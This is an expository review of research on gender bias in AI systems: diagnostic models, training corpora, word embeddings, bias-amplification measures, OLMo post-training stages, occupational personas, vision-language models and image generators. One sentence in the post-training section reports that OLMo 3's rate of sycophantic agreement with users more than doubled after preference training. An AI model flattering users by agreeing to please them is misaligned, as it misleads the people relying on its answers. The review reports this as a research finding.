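Tsintsiper and colleagues argued that real sex differences in disease prevalence could not explain such uniform answers. For example, depression and anxiety are at most about twice as common in women as in men. But the forced choice may explain part of the uniformity, because a model that always gives its most likely answer can turn a modest majority into 100%, as in the earlier engineer example.

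The researchers also ran a gender-swap test, asking for the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each case. In 58% to 78% of the pairs, depending on the model, the two lists differed by at least one diagnosis. Some of this difference was probably random, since language models often give different answers to the same question, and the lists became less alike when the researchers raised a setting that makes answers more variable. To measure the effect of sex, they would need to know how much two lists for the same sex differ. A difference between the lists also does not show that the woman's list was worse.

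A later study, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026), measured whether the diagnoses were correct. It changed the patient's stated sex and race in 286 published radiology cases and gave each version to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with either the images or a written description of them, for a total of 123,552 answers.

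When given written descriptions, GPT-5 was right between 80.5% and 82.3% of the time for every combination of sex, race and prompt. Across all three models, 4 of 72 comparisons between women and men were statistically significant. Horiuchi and colleagues concluded that the models were biased by sex, but they didn't correct for the number of comparisons. At the usual threshold, chance alone would produce between three and four significant results. Their data therefore provide little evidence of a sex bias in accuracy.

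The results do not rule out a sex difference in accuracy either. The cases had been in print for up to 26 years, so a model might have learned the published answers and repeated them regardless of the patient's sex. The researchers also excluded diseases that are much more common in one sex, where stereotypes might have the most influence.

Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, had six models answer 117 diagnostic quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* while acting in turn as a female doctor, a male doctor and a doctor of unspecified gender. Each model's three answers were consistent, meaning all right or all wrong, for between 91.5% and 97.4% of the questions, depending on the model. Three different wrong answers would therefore count as consistent.

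The models were less consistent when asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, gave the same answer in all three roles for 59% of cases, compared with 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and over 90% for GPT-4.1. In the role of a male doctor, Llama more often answered that the patient's gender was relevant. These results show that an irrelevant instruction can change a model's judgement, but they do not show that women receive worse diagnoses.

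### Which causes the evidence can separate

Researchers can isolate the effect of having too few women by varying the share of women in the data while keeping disease equally common in both sexes, as in the 2020 X-ray experiment. Having too few women reduced accuracy in that experiment, but the gaps that remain in balanced data must have other causes. Tests on cropped X-rays indicate that breast tissue is unlikely to be the main cause of the gaps in the two X-ray collections, but they don't rule out other anatomical differences.

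A model might miss a disease in women because it uses a shortcut, treating being female as a sign of health, or because it has seen too few ill women to learn how the disease looks in them. These explanations are hard to separate in the experiment by Knopp and colleagues, because the training set with five ill men for every ill woman contained only four ill women. An experiment could distinguish them by keeping the number of ill women constant and changing only the number of healthy women and men.

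Wrong diagnoses in the data are even harder to rule out. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), researchers deliberately introduced wrong labels for breast scans from one group of scanner manufacturers. The model recognised 89.8% of the positive cases in that group when they chose its cutoff using correct labels, but 51.8% when they used the wrong ones.

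Those researchers knew which labels were wrong because they had changed those labels themselves. In ordinary hospital data, a model's lower score for women could mean that the disease is harder to see in their scans, or that the model is right in some cases where the recorded diagnosis is wrong.

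## How language models learn from text that mentions women less

A language model writes one word at a time. Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Exposing the Unsaid* as a chain in which each word becomes part of the context for the next. If a model picks "he" in the first line of a story about an engineer, it will usually keep writing about a man.

The choice of pronoun reflects how often each one followed "engineer" in the training text, as in the earlier example. Suppose "he" appears three times as often as "she" in a corpus. The corpus has 100 sentences that begin "The engineer said that" followed by one of the two pronouns, 100 similar sentences about a baker, and 100 about a nurse. The counts below are invented.

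| Job | Followed by "he" | Followed by "she" | Chance of "she" | Chance of "she" if every "she" sentence appeared three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 90 | 10 | 10% | 25% |
| Baker | 75 | 25 | 25% | 50% |
| Nurse | 30 | 70 | 70% | 88% |

This text has no special link between bakers and men, but a model that copies it will still make three out of four bakers male, only because the corpus mentions women less. The text does link engineers to men, because "she" is rarer near "engineer" than in the corpus as a whole. Tripling the sentences about women would make the two pronouns equally common and make half of the bakers women, but most engineers would still be men, and nurses would be more skewed toward women than before.

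Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, used a score that removes the overall shortage and leaves only the association between a word and a gender. For a word *w* it comes to

δ(*w*) = log [ (*w* near "she" ÷ *w* near "he") ÷ (all "she" ÷ all "he") ].

With natural logarithms, the baker scores 0, the engineer −1.1 and the nurse 1.9. Tripling the sentences about women leaves all three scores unchanged.

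Both effects appear in real text. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, counted sentences containing each pronoun in four collections that developers used to train early language models. They also counted how many of those sentences named a stereotypically male or female job. Their counts give these ratios of "he" sentences to "she" sentences:

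| Corpus | All sentences | With a stereotypically male job | With a stereotypically female job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Billion Word Benchmark | 3.3 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| BooksCorpus | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| English Wikipedia | 3.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| WebText (partial release) | 3.1 | 4.7 | 2.0 |

"He" was more common than "she" in every corpus, even near stereotypically female jobs. On Wikipedia, those jobs had no extra link to women. Like other counts of nearby words, the ratios of "he" to "she" are only a rough guide to who held the jobs.

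Belem and colleagues then tested 28 models on sentences that had no strongly gendered words apart from the pronouns. Of these models, 22 gave "We appreciate that he's here" a higher probability than the same sentence with "she". They called a model neutral on a pair of sentences if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of pairs, and stricter limits on gendered words made little difference.

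Belem and colleagues found this surprising and asked where the bias came from. The overall shortage of women in the training text could explain much of it. A sentence whose words all score 0 on δ can still appear two or three times as often with "he" as with "she", and a model that copied that ratio would fail the test. The shortage wouldn't explain a preference for "she", but the models consistently favoured the male sentences on the filtered versions of two older benchmarks.

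### Word vectors

Researchers first measured these associations in word embeddings, an older technique that turns each word into a list of numbers called a vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word vectors trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. Subtracting one vector from another can capture a relationship between two words. In these vectors, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", and also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

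Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked jobs along the line from "she" to "he". The jobs furthest toward "she" included homemaker, nurse and receptionist, while those furthest toward "he" included skipper, philosopher and captain. American crowd workers agreed that the associations matched common stereotypes. Some links to gender were indirect. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and the researchers attributed 67% of its link with softball to gender.

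Word vectors can capture an association that simple counts get backwards. Writers specify "male nurse", like "female engineer", because the gender is unexpected, and "male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse". Counting those phrases would make nursing look like a man's job. But the vector for "nurse" is closer to the vectors for female words than to those for male words, because it depends on all the contexts where the word appears.

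In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published a standard test for such associations, modelled on a psychological test of people's implicit attitudes. One version asks whether men's names are closer to words about careers, and women's names to words about family. As Tan and Celis set it out, each name gets a score,

*s* = average cosine with career words − average cosine with family words,

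and the size of the effect is

*d* = (average *s* for men's names − average *s* for women's names) ÷ standard deviation of *s* over all the names.

Tan and Celis got 1.81 for one set of older word vectors, where the largest possible value is 2. Newer models gave much weaker results. In the older vectors, 73% of all their gender tests showed a significant stereotypical association, compared with 32% in the smaller of two BERT models and 15% in the larger of two GPT-2 models. The newer models give a word a different vector in each sentence, which makes the test harder to apply. Tan and Celis also repeat a warning from earlier research that a weak result doesn't show an absence of bias.

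The associations partly reflect who does which job. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.57 between the gender association of a job's vector and the shares of men and women who did that job in the United Kingdom. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) used American employment figures and found that jobs with about equal numbers of women and men had no measurable gender association in the Google News vectors. But in vectors trained on texts from different decades, occupations were on average more closely associated with men.

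### How a model can exceed its data

Bias amplification needs a precise definition, because a model that only copies a skewed corpus also produces skewed text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, defined the bias of an activity *o* toward a gender *g* as

*b*(*o*, *g*) = *c*(*o*, *g*) ÷ [*c*(*o*, women) + *c*(*o*, men)],

where *c* counts the pictures in which a person of that gender does the activity. Amplification is *b* in the model's predictions minus *b* in the training data. The average covers each activity together with the gender that makes up more than half of its training pictures.

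Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training data, but 84% in the trained model's predictions. Across 212 activities, the share of the more common gender rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and by 7.2 points where that share was already above 70%.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found serious problems with this measure, which compares each share with one half even when the dataset has far more men than women. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that Zhao and colleagues also used, men were 71% of the people overall but 56% of those pictured with an oven. Because 56% is more than half, the measure counted ovens as linked to men, so it recorded a fall in bias when the model linked ovens more strongly with women. Their alternative compares how often a gender and an object appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated.

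The older measure also mixes up two kinds of mistake. A model might report a keyboard because it sees a man, or report a man because it sees a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky's version calculates a separate difference for each:

- gender affecting the object: P(model reports a keyboard | man) − P(keyboard | man)
- object affecting the gender: P(model reports a man | keyboard) − P(man | keyboard)

For keyboards, the first difference was −0.0012 and the second was +0.08. The model predicted slightly too few keyboards in pictures of men but too many men in pictures of keyboards, so the error was in how it recognised gender. According to *DPA* (2024), no earlier measure, including this one, could capture both increases and decreases in each kind of bias when the training data were balanced.

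Nearly all of the amplification that Zhao and colleagues measured in COCO came from their model labelling too many people as men, with little strengthening of the links between gender and particular objects. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men when 71.2% were. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cutoff so that the model labelled the right overall share of people as men, the average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

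A model can also exaggerate the imbalance in its data by guessing the likelier answer when it is unsure. Wang and Russakovsky give an example with 40 pictures of women, 30 of whom are painting, and 40 pictures of men, 10 of whom are painting. Suppose a model always recognises the person's gender but cannot make out the activity in 40% of the pictures. It will make the fewest mistakes if it guesses "painting" for every unclear picture of a woman and "not painting" for every unclear picture of a man. It then labels 34 women and 6 men as painting, so women make up 85% of the predicted painters, compared with 75% in the data.

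*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in controlled experiments. Models amplified bias mainly when they could recognise a person's group more easily than the thing they had to predict. How much they amplified it also varied with their accuracy, size and overconfidence, and with the amount of training data.

The way a program picks words from a language model's predictions can add to the skew, even if it doesn't always pick the most likely word. Many programs use a setting called temperature, and values below 1 make likely words even more likely. If a model gives "he" a probability of 80% and "she" 20%, a temperature of 0.7 raises the probability of "he" to 88%.

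### From Dolma to OLMo 7B

Thaler and colleagues compared the first OLMo's output with Dolma, a corpus of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each of the 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted gendered words in sentences that named the job. Of the 28 occupations that leaned female, homemaker leaned furthest, at 84.8%.

They then had three versions of OLMo 7B write about each occupation. They used 23 prompts, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and four sampling settings, and generated 50 texts for each combination, just over 3 million in total. To measure amplification, they subtracted women's share in the corpus sample from women's share in the generated texts. A negative figure means women had a smaller share in the generated texts than in the corpus sample. The table gives this difference in percentage points for some groups of jobs.

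| Jobs | Base model | After fine-tuning on example answers | After further training on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Transport | −11.2 | +2.6 | +22.2 |
| Doctors, nurses and similar | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Computing and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Natural and social sciences | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
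| Published average for all jobs | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The base model's figure was negative for every group of jobs except cleaning, and its results hardly changed with the prompt or the sampling setting. In the two tuned versions, the correlation with the corpus fell to moderate or low, but the broad division between men's and women's jobs remained.

Some of the change between versions may come from the prompts rather than the training. The base model completed unfinished sentences, while the tuned versions answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber". Thaler and colleagues used different prompts because the base model couldn't answer requests coherently.

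The comparison with the corpus has a similar weakness. In Dolma, the researchers counted every gendered word in a sentence that named the job, but they discarded generated texts that mixed male and female words. Discarding mixed texts can exaggerate a majority. If each text had three gendered words, chosen independently with a 40% chance of being female, 6.4% of texts would have only female words and 21.6% only male words, so women's share of the remaining texts would be 23%. The generated texts usually refer to one person, so the distortion would be smaller, but it could explain some of the base model's 8.5-point drop.

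The word lists also add noise. For example, they count "husband" as a male word, so a sentence about a nurse and her husband makes nursing look more male. The base model's shortage of women doesn't extend to every model in the same family, as OLMo 3 showed.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied when such associations form in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They tested more than 780 saved versions of several models on pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and recorded which sentence each version gave the higher probability. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, stereotyped preferences rose fastest during the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was acquiring basic language skills. From step 2,000 onward, but not at the start, these preferences were reliably linked to word associations in the training text, even after allowing for word frequency and sentence length. The results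 cover race, religion and other categories as well as gender.

### Retraining on altered text

A correlation between a corpus and a model could have other causes, so some researchers have changed the text and retrained the model. In *Pythia* (2023), they repeated the last 7% of pretraining for models of four sizes, using the same documents in the same order and changing only the masculine pronouns to feminine ones. For one model, they also did the same for the last 21%.

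Stereotyping fell in every model, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from a bias toward stereotypical pronouns for jobs to a bias against them. General language ability barely declined. This is strong evidence that pronouns in the training text affect a model's bias, and that changing them late in training can undo much of what the model learned earlier. But the replacement both made women more common throughout the text and linked them to every job, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

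In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a more selective change to the training of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They asked the model whom the pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and identified the professions for which it was right only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. Then they went back to an early stage of pretraining, found the documents that mentioned those professions, and swapped the stereotypical pronouns, changing "he" to "she" for male-dominated jobs and the reverse for female-dominated ones.

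The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and other sentences shrank in both models and for both kinds of job, and it shrank more in the smaller model. The researchers ran each version three times because even training on identical data gave slightly different results. Some bias remained after the swap. The model had already seen many unaltered documents, and Nadkarni and colleagues concluded that pronouns appearing in the same documents as a profession are one of several causes of the bias.

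Both adding training text and replacing it can reduce gender bias. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) reports that training BERT on Wikipedia sentences together with copies that had the gendered words swapped weakened the links between gender and professions. Further training an already trained model on only the swapped copies had a larger effect, but sometimes reversed the links. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), Hossain, Haque and colleagues continued BERT's training on gender-balanced text, and its bias score for "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08.

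The effect of changing a whole source of text is harder to interpret. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on two benchmarks. But a blend of two corpora, with 75% from one, produced a higher overall stereotype score (63.5%) than either corpus alone (61.0% and 61.9%). Differences this small may be partly chance, because overall scores typically varied by about one percentage point across ten smaller models trained on the same data with different random starting points.

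A model can learn a general tendency toward masculine forms rather than a separate gender ratio for each word. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined systems that translate speech into languages where many nouns have masculine and feminine forms. If the systems had copied their training data word by word, they would have chosen the more common form of each term, but none of them followed that pattern closely. They had learned a broader tendency toward masculine forms from the data, which can affect even words that the training text uses mostly for women.

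## How post-training changes the way models portray women

Post-training can greatly change how often a language model writes about women while barely changing the associations it learned between gender and particular jobs. It often has three stages, and each could change which gender the model writes about by default in a different way.

After supervised fine-tuning, a model will write about more women if women appear more often in the example answers than in web pages. Thaler and colleagues found that in the examples used to fine-tune the first OLMo, 72% of the gendered words linked to computing jobs were male, but slightly more than half of those linked to installation and repair jobs were female.

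The second stage uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Suppose the main character is a woman in 45% of the preferred stories and 35% of the rejected ones, and that the model currently writes about a woman with probability *q*. At the start of training, the push toward women is proportional to

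(0.45 − *q*) − (0.35 − *q*) = 0.10.

The *q* cancels out, so the pairs push the model toward women even though most of the preferred stories are about men, and they push just as hard if the model already writes mostly about women. In the first OLMo's preference data, both sets of answers were skewed toward men, but the average imbalance was smaller in the preferred answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%).

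The rewards in the third stage depend on a program's checks, not on a character's gender, so any shift in how the model portrays women would be a side effect.

### OLMo 3, stage by stage

Gadhia and colleagues tested OLMo 3 before post-training and after each of its three stages. They asked each version for stories of up to 300 words about workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university education. The prompts stated the worker's gender for half of the 19,200 stories and left it unspecified for the rest. A second language model classified the worker's gender from names, pronouns and other cues. When the prompt had stated the gender, the classification matched it 90.5% of the time.

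The table shows how the odds that a worker was female changed when the model chose. The same odds ratio changes a percentage by different amounts depending on the starting percentage, so the last two columns, calculated for this report, apply it to two hypothetical jobs.

| Version | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval | Job with 50% women in the base model | Job with 5% women in the base model |
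|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | – | 50% | 5% |
| After fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% | 11% |
| After DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% | 13% |
| After checkable rewards | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% | 14% |

Most of the increase came with fine-tuning. The later increases were smaller and their confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the evidence that each stage contributed is weaker than the steady rise suggests.

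Occupation affected whether models portrayed a person as a woman far more than post-training did. The odds that the person was a woman were more than a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter. A university education doubled the odds that the person was a woman.

OLMo 3 chose a woman more often than 2025 US workforce figures would predict in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and the gap widened at each stage. The study didn't examine OLMo 3's pretraining data, so it can't explain why this base model already favored women when the first OLMo's base model didn't. The tests also differed in that the OLMo 3 prompts invited the model to fill in missing details such as "name, gender, ethnicity", which may have drawn attention to gender. The results for the 15 jobs may overstate the tendency to choose women, because the researchers selected the jobs partly by how the base model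 behaved in an early trial.

The fine-tuning data don't explain the shift either. They contained about 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male ones, or 7.7% more female words. If the model's odds of portraying a woman had risen in the same proportion, they would have been 1.08 times the base model's, not 2.31 times. Mentions of most of the 15 occupations leaned male, which should have pushed the model toward portraying men.

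At least two possible explanations remain. The researchers judged the gender linked to each occupation using only the users' side of the examples, but fine-tuning normally teaches a model to write the answers, which could contain more women in the same jobs. The prompts could also explain the difference, because their wording changed between the base model and the tuned versions, as it did with the first OLMo.

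The preference pairs might account for some of the later increase. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected answer from a much smaller one. After DPO, OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled. If the larger Qwen model also writes about more women than the smaller one, the pairs could have taught OLMo 3 to do the same, but the experiment didn't test gender.

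When the prompt stated the worker's gender, post-training made the stories about men more varied than the stories about women. Gadhia and colleagues turned each story into a vector and measured the average distance between stories written from the same prompt. In the base model, stories about women were more varied by 0.23 standard deviations. Fine-tuning increased the variety of stories about men by 0.99 standard deviations and of stories about women by 0.27. After the two later stages, the variety of stories about women was no longer clearly different from the base model's. Stories about men were still well above their base level, and were more varied than stories about women by about half a standard deviation.

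This pattern disappeared when the model chose the gender itself, so being told to write about a woman seems to narrow what the tuned model writes. Post-training also made the tone of stories about both genders less positive, but the drop was smaller for women.

### One gender for each job

Commercial models also write about many women, but the gender of the people they describe varies surprisingly little within a job. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, all since superseded, for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. They collected 10,000 profiles per job from each model except DeepSeek, which supplied 1,000.

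In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral each gave every profile the same gender. The more common gender made up 99% of GPT-4's profiles and 89% of Gemini's. The researchers used the models' default settings, which normally allow some randomness, and sent each request separately.

The majority gender in the models' profiles of an occupation usually matched the majority in the workforce. It didn't in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and in 20 of those the profiles were mostly of women, though the job is mostly male. Women are 23% of American chefs, but between 59% and 100% of the chefs in the profiles, depending on the model. Gemini made 78% of engineers and 85% of software developers women, compared with 15% and 20% in the workforce. Truck drivers, construction workers and electricians were still overwhelmingly male in the profiles.

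It is less clear whether the models favour women overall. Van der Linden and colleagues report that women were modestly overrepresented on average, but their regression across all four models puts women 6.1 percentage points below their workforce share in the median occupation. Separate regressions for each model put women 7 to 11 points above their share in three models and 7.6 points below it in Gemini, the model with the most reversals. Because the models portray nearly every job as close to 0% or 100% women, a fitted curve is unreliable in the middle. The lack of variation within jobs doesn't depend on the regression.

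### Ambiguous pictures

Models that answer questions about pictures can have the opposite default. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four post-trained models in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. They generated pictures of faceless or hidden figures in 15 occupations, with 60 pictures for each, and had a person discard any that showed gender.

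When asked what the person was doing, three of the four models almost always avoided mentioning gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes mentioned it and usually said the person was a man. When the researchers asked for a one-word guess, male or female, all four models answered "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, though 92% of American hairdressers are women. They also answered "male" for most florists and babysitters. Makeup artists were the only group that every model labeled mostly female.

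Marin-Llobet and colleagues measured whether the models associated each picture more with male or female words before answering, using a list of each. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and represents each patch as a vector, which changes as it passes through the network's layers. At each layer, the researchers converted the patch's vector into the form the model uses for text and found the 20 closest words on the lists. They scored the patch by averaging these words, counting each female word as +1 and each male word as −1, so a patch with 15 female words and 5 male words scored 0.5. The picture's score was the average of the 5% of patches that scored furthest from zero.

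Pictures of firefighters had male-leaning scores at every layer. Pictures of florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers had female-leaning scores in the middle layers, but that lean disappeared near the final layer, and in some cases the score became male-leaning. The researchers never saw a male lean disappear in this way.

The female lean affects the answer. When the researchers removed a gender-related component from the middle of one model, it answered "female" for 30% of nurse pictures instead of 65%. Adding a female component to pictures from three other occupations raised "female" answers from about 22% to 100%, while adding a random component of the same size had almost no effect. These checks used only 20 or 30 pictures per job.

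The figure in the picture has no visible gender, so a female lean in the middle layers for a florist reflects a stereotype about flower shops. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the lean. The result is better evidence that a model's answer can be a poor guide to its associations than that the model had the right answer and didn't give it.

### Correction or concealment

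These results may mean that post-training corrects a shortage of women inherited from the web. The first OLMo fits this interpretation best. Thaler and colleagues measured how far each job was from an even split between women and men. The average distance fell from 35 percentage points in the base model to 21 after fine-tuning, then rose to 25 after preference training, as the model began to overrepresent women in many jobs.

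In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for stories about workers in 106 occupations. Typically, 65% to 80% or more of the main characters were women. GPT-2 XL, which predates the kind of post-training the newer models received, made 82% of its characters men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from those models in size and pretraining data, and OLMo 3's base model leaned toward female characters without any post-training, so the comparison can't show what caused the change.

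Post-training may instead change what a model expresses while leaving the learned associations in place. Yahia and colleagues tested this in three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, before and after post-training. They disrupted the model's internal representation of the person in a stereotyped sentence, for example by adding noise to the word "girl", and then restored the original values at one point in the network at a time. Restoring values at the same points brought back the stereotyped preference in both the base and post-trained versions. In the post-trained model, values copied from the base model restored the preference about as well as the model's own values did.

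Indirect questions can reveal associations that direct ones miss. In an experiment described in *Could you be wrong* (2025), most of the models tested passed explicit tests for bias but still paired names such as John and Sara with words such as "professional" and "kitchen" in stereotyped ways. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that post-training increased this kind of bias, but they studied race, and the result may not hold for gender.

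A gendered object can influence a model's guess about a person's gender even when it has nothing to do with the person. In *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026), sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" raised the share of "female" guesses from 14.2% to 34.8%. This result combines nine models, including both base and tuned versions, so it doesn't show whether post-training weakened the effect.

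The picture study compared the base and post-trained versions of only one model. The base version already showed the late loss of the female lean, and post-training made this asymmetry stronger.

The evidence for the two readings, correction and concealment, mostly concerns different things. Counts of characters measure how often a model writes about women, which post-training can change a lot. Rankings of jobs and tests of internal associations measure which roles a model links to women, and these change much less. "Correction" fairly describes what fine-tuning did to the first OLMo. It doesn't fit OLMo 3, which didn't underrepresent women in most of the jobs tested before post-training and then moved further from the workforce figures. "Concealment" isn't quite accurate either, because the stereotypes are still visible in the stories about carpenters and secretaries.

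### Why more women doesn't mean a more accurate picture

A model can portray a realistic number of women overall while exaggerating the stereotype for each occupation. Suppose it writes about 100 engineers and 100 nurses. If they matched the American workforce, about 15 of the engineers and 87 of the nurses would be women, for a total of 102. A model that wrote about 2 female engineers and 100 female nurses would reach the same total, but with too few female engineers and too many female nurses.

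*More Women, Same Stereotypes* found that models can raise the number of women and still rank jobs by gender much as people's stereotypes do. In all ten models, the ranking matched people's ratings in an older survey more closely than it matched employment figures. The difference was modest, at 0.03 to 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Part of it may arise because the official statistics group jobs, such as "writer" and "author", that the survey rated separately.

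Whether a model's portrayal of women should match the workforce depends on what the text is for. Gadhia and colleagues used the employment figures as a reference point, not a target, and van der Linden and colleagues noted that extra women in high-status jobs could be seen as aspirational. In the persona audit, three of the four models typically gave women and men in the same job identical salaries, while the median gap in the official figures was $7,592 in men's favour. Equal salaries might suit a novelist, but they would mislead a company using the profiles to estimate its customers' earnings.

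## Women in generated images and machine translation

A realistic picture of a doctor's face usually indicates the doctor's gender, as do most Spanish sentences about a doctor, while a written story can leave it unspecified. When the user doesn't specify a gender, image generators and translation software therefore usually have to choose one.

### How a caption becomes a picture

Most of the image generators in published tests are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture, and the model learns to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. After billions of examples, the model can turn pure noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step, guided by a user's prompt.

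The prompt "a doctor" fits a woman as well as a man, so which one the picture shows depends on the starting noise. As with a language model's pronouns, the odds depend on how often women and men appear in similar training examples, in this case pictures with similar captions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a generator that instead builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes, but it also has to fill in the doctor's gender when the prompt doesn't specify it.

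### Captions that name gender when it is unusual

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's images with its training images. In the paper's example, women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the generated images, which looks like strong bias amplification.

The captions suggest another explanation. Women were 40% of the engineers whose captions named a gender, and 10% of the rest. These counts for 100 training pictures fit those percentages:

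| Caption | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a gender, as in "female engineer" | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Doesn't name a gender | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| All captions | 25 | 75 | 25% |

Test prompts such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" resemble the captions in the second row. A model that copied that row exactly would draw women in 10% of its images. In this example, caption writers named the gender of 20 of the 25 women but only 30 of the 75 men. The pattern was similar in the real captions for mechanics, which gave the gender of 68% of the women and 30% of the men.

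Seshadri and colleagues adapted Zhao and colleagues' measure of amplification to compare how far the generated and training pictures were from an even gender split. For engineers, the generated pictures were 40 points from an even split. The training pictures were 25 points from it when all captions were included, so the amplification was 15 points. With only the captions that don't name a gender, the training pictures were also 40 points from an even split, so the amplification was zero.

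Seshadri and colleagues first measured an average amplification of 12.6 points across 62 occupations. It fell to 8.7 when they left out captions that named a gender, and to 4.4 when they also chose the captions closest in wording to the prompts. Wording matters because a caption about a "president" may refer to the head of a company, while the model usually drew a head of state. When they used the training captions as prompts, amplification was only 0.7 points, partly because many captions specified which gender to draw. For captions that didn't, it was 2.1 points.

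Most of the apparent amplification came from comparing dissimilar texts, though some remains unexplained. This doesn't change the result for a user who types "an engineer" and gets 10% women. The finding suggests that adding many pictures captioned "female engineer" could raise women's share of the data but hardly change what the prompt "an engineer" produces.

### Audits from DALL-E 2 to current generators

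Early audits usually compared generated pictures with the workforce, not with the training data. *The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025) summarises an audit of over 15,000 pictures from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. The pictures showed too few women in male-dominated jobs and too many in female-dominated ones.

Open image models often drew men even in jobs that women mostly do. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, made 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. If the pictures had matched the US workforce, about half would have shown women, but only 24% did. Women make up 92% of American hairstylists but 31% of those drawn by SDXL, one of the four versions. Women's share of all pictures was 23% in the oldest version, 19% in SDXL and 30% in the newest one tested, SD 3 Medium.

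Commercial generators followed job stereotypes more closely. In July 2025, Contreras began testing 13 of them for *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), using 75 prompts and generating one picture per prompt. The table gives the percentage of men in the US workforce, in the pictures from all 13 generators combined, and in the pictures from four of the generators separately. The workforce figure in the last column is an average of the other three workforce figures.

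| | Stereotypically male jobs | Jobs with no strong stereotype | Stereotypically female jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81.1% | 49.8% | 17.0% | 49.3% |
| All 13 generators | 93.0% | 68.3% | 22.5% | 61.0% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96.0% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 66.7% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 96.0% | 44.0% | 16.0% | 52.0% |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96.0% | 40.0% | 4.0% | 46.7% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64.0% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 48.6% |

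Gen-4 drew men in 24 of the 25 stereotypically male jobs and in only one of the 25 stereotypically female ones, which makes its total look balanced. Nova Canvas came closest to an even split in each group, so it showed a smaller share of women in stereotypically female jobs than the workforce has.

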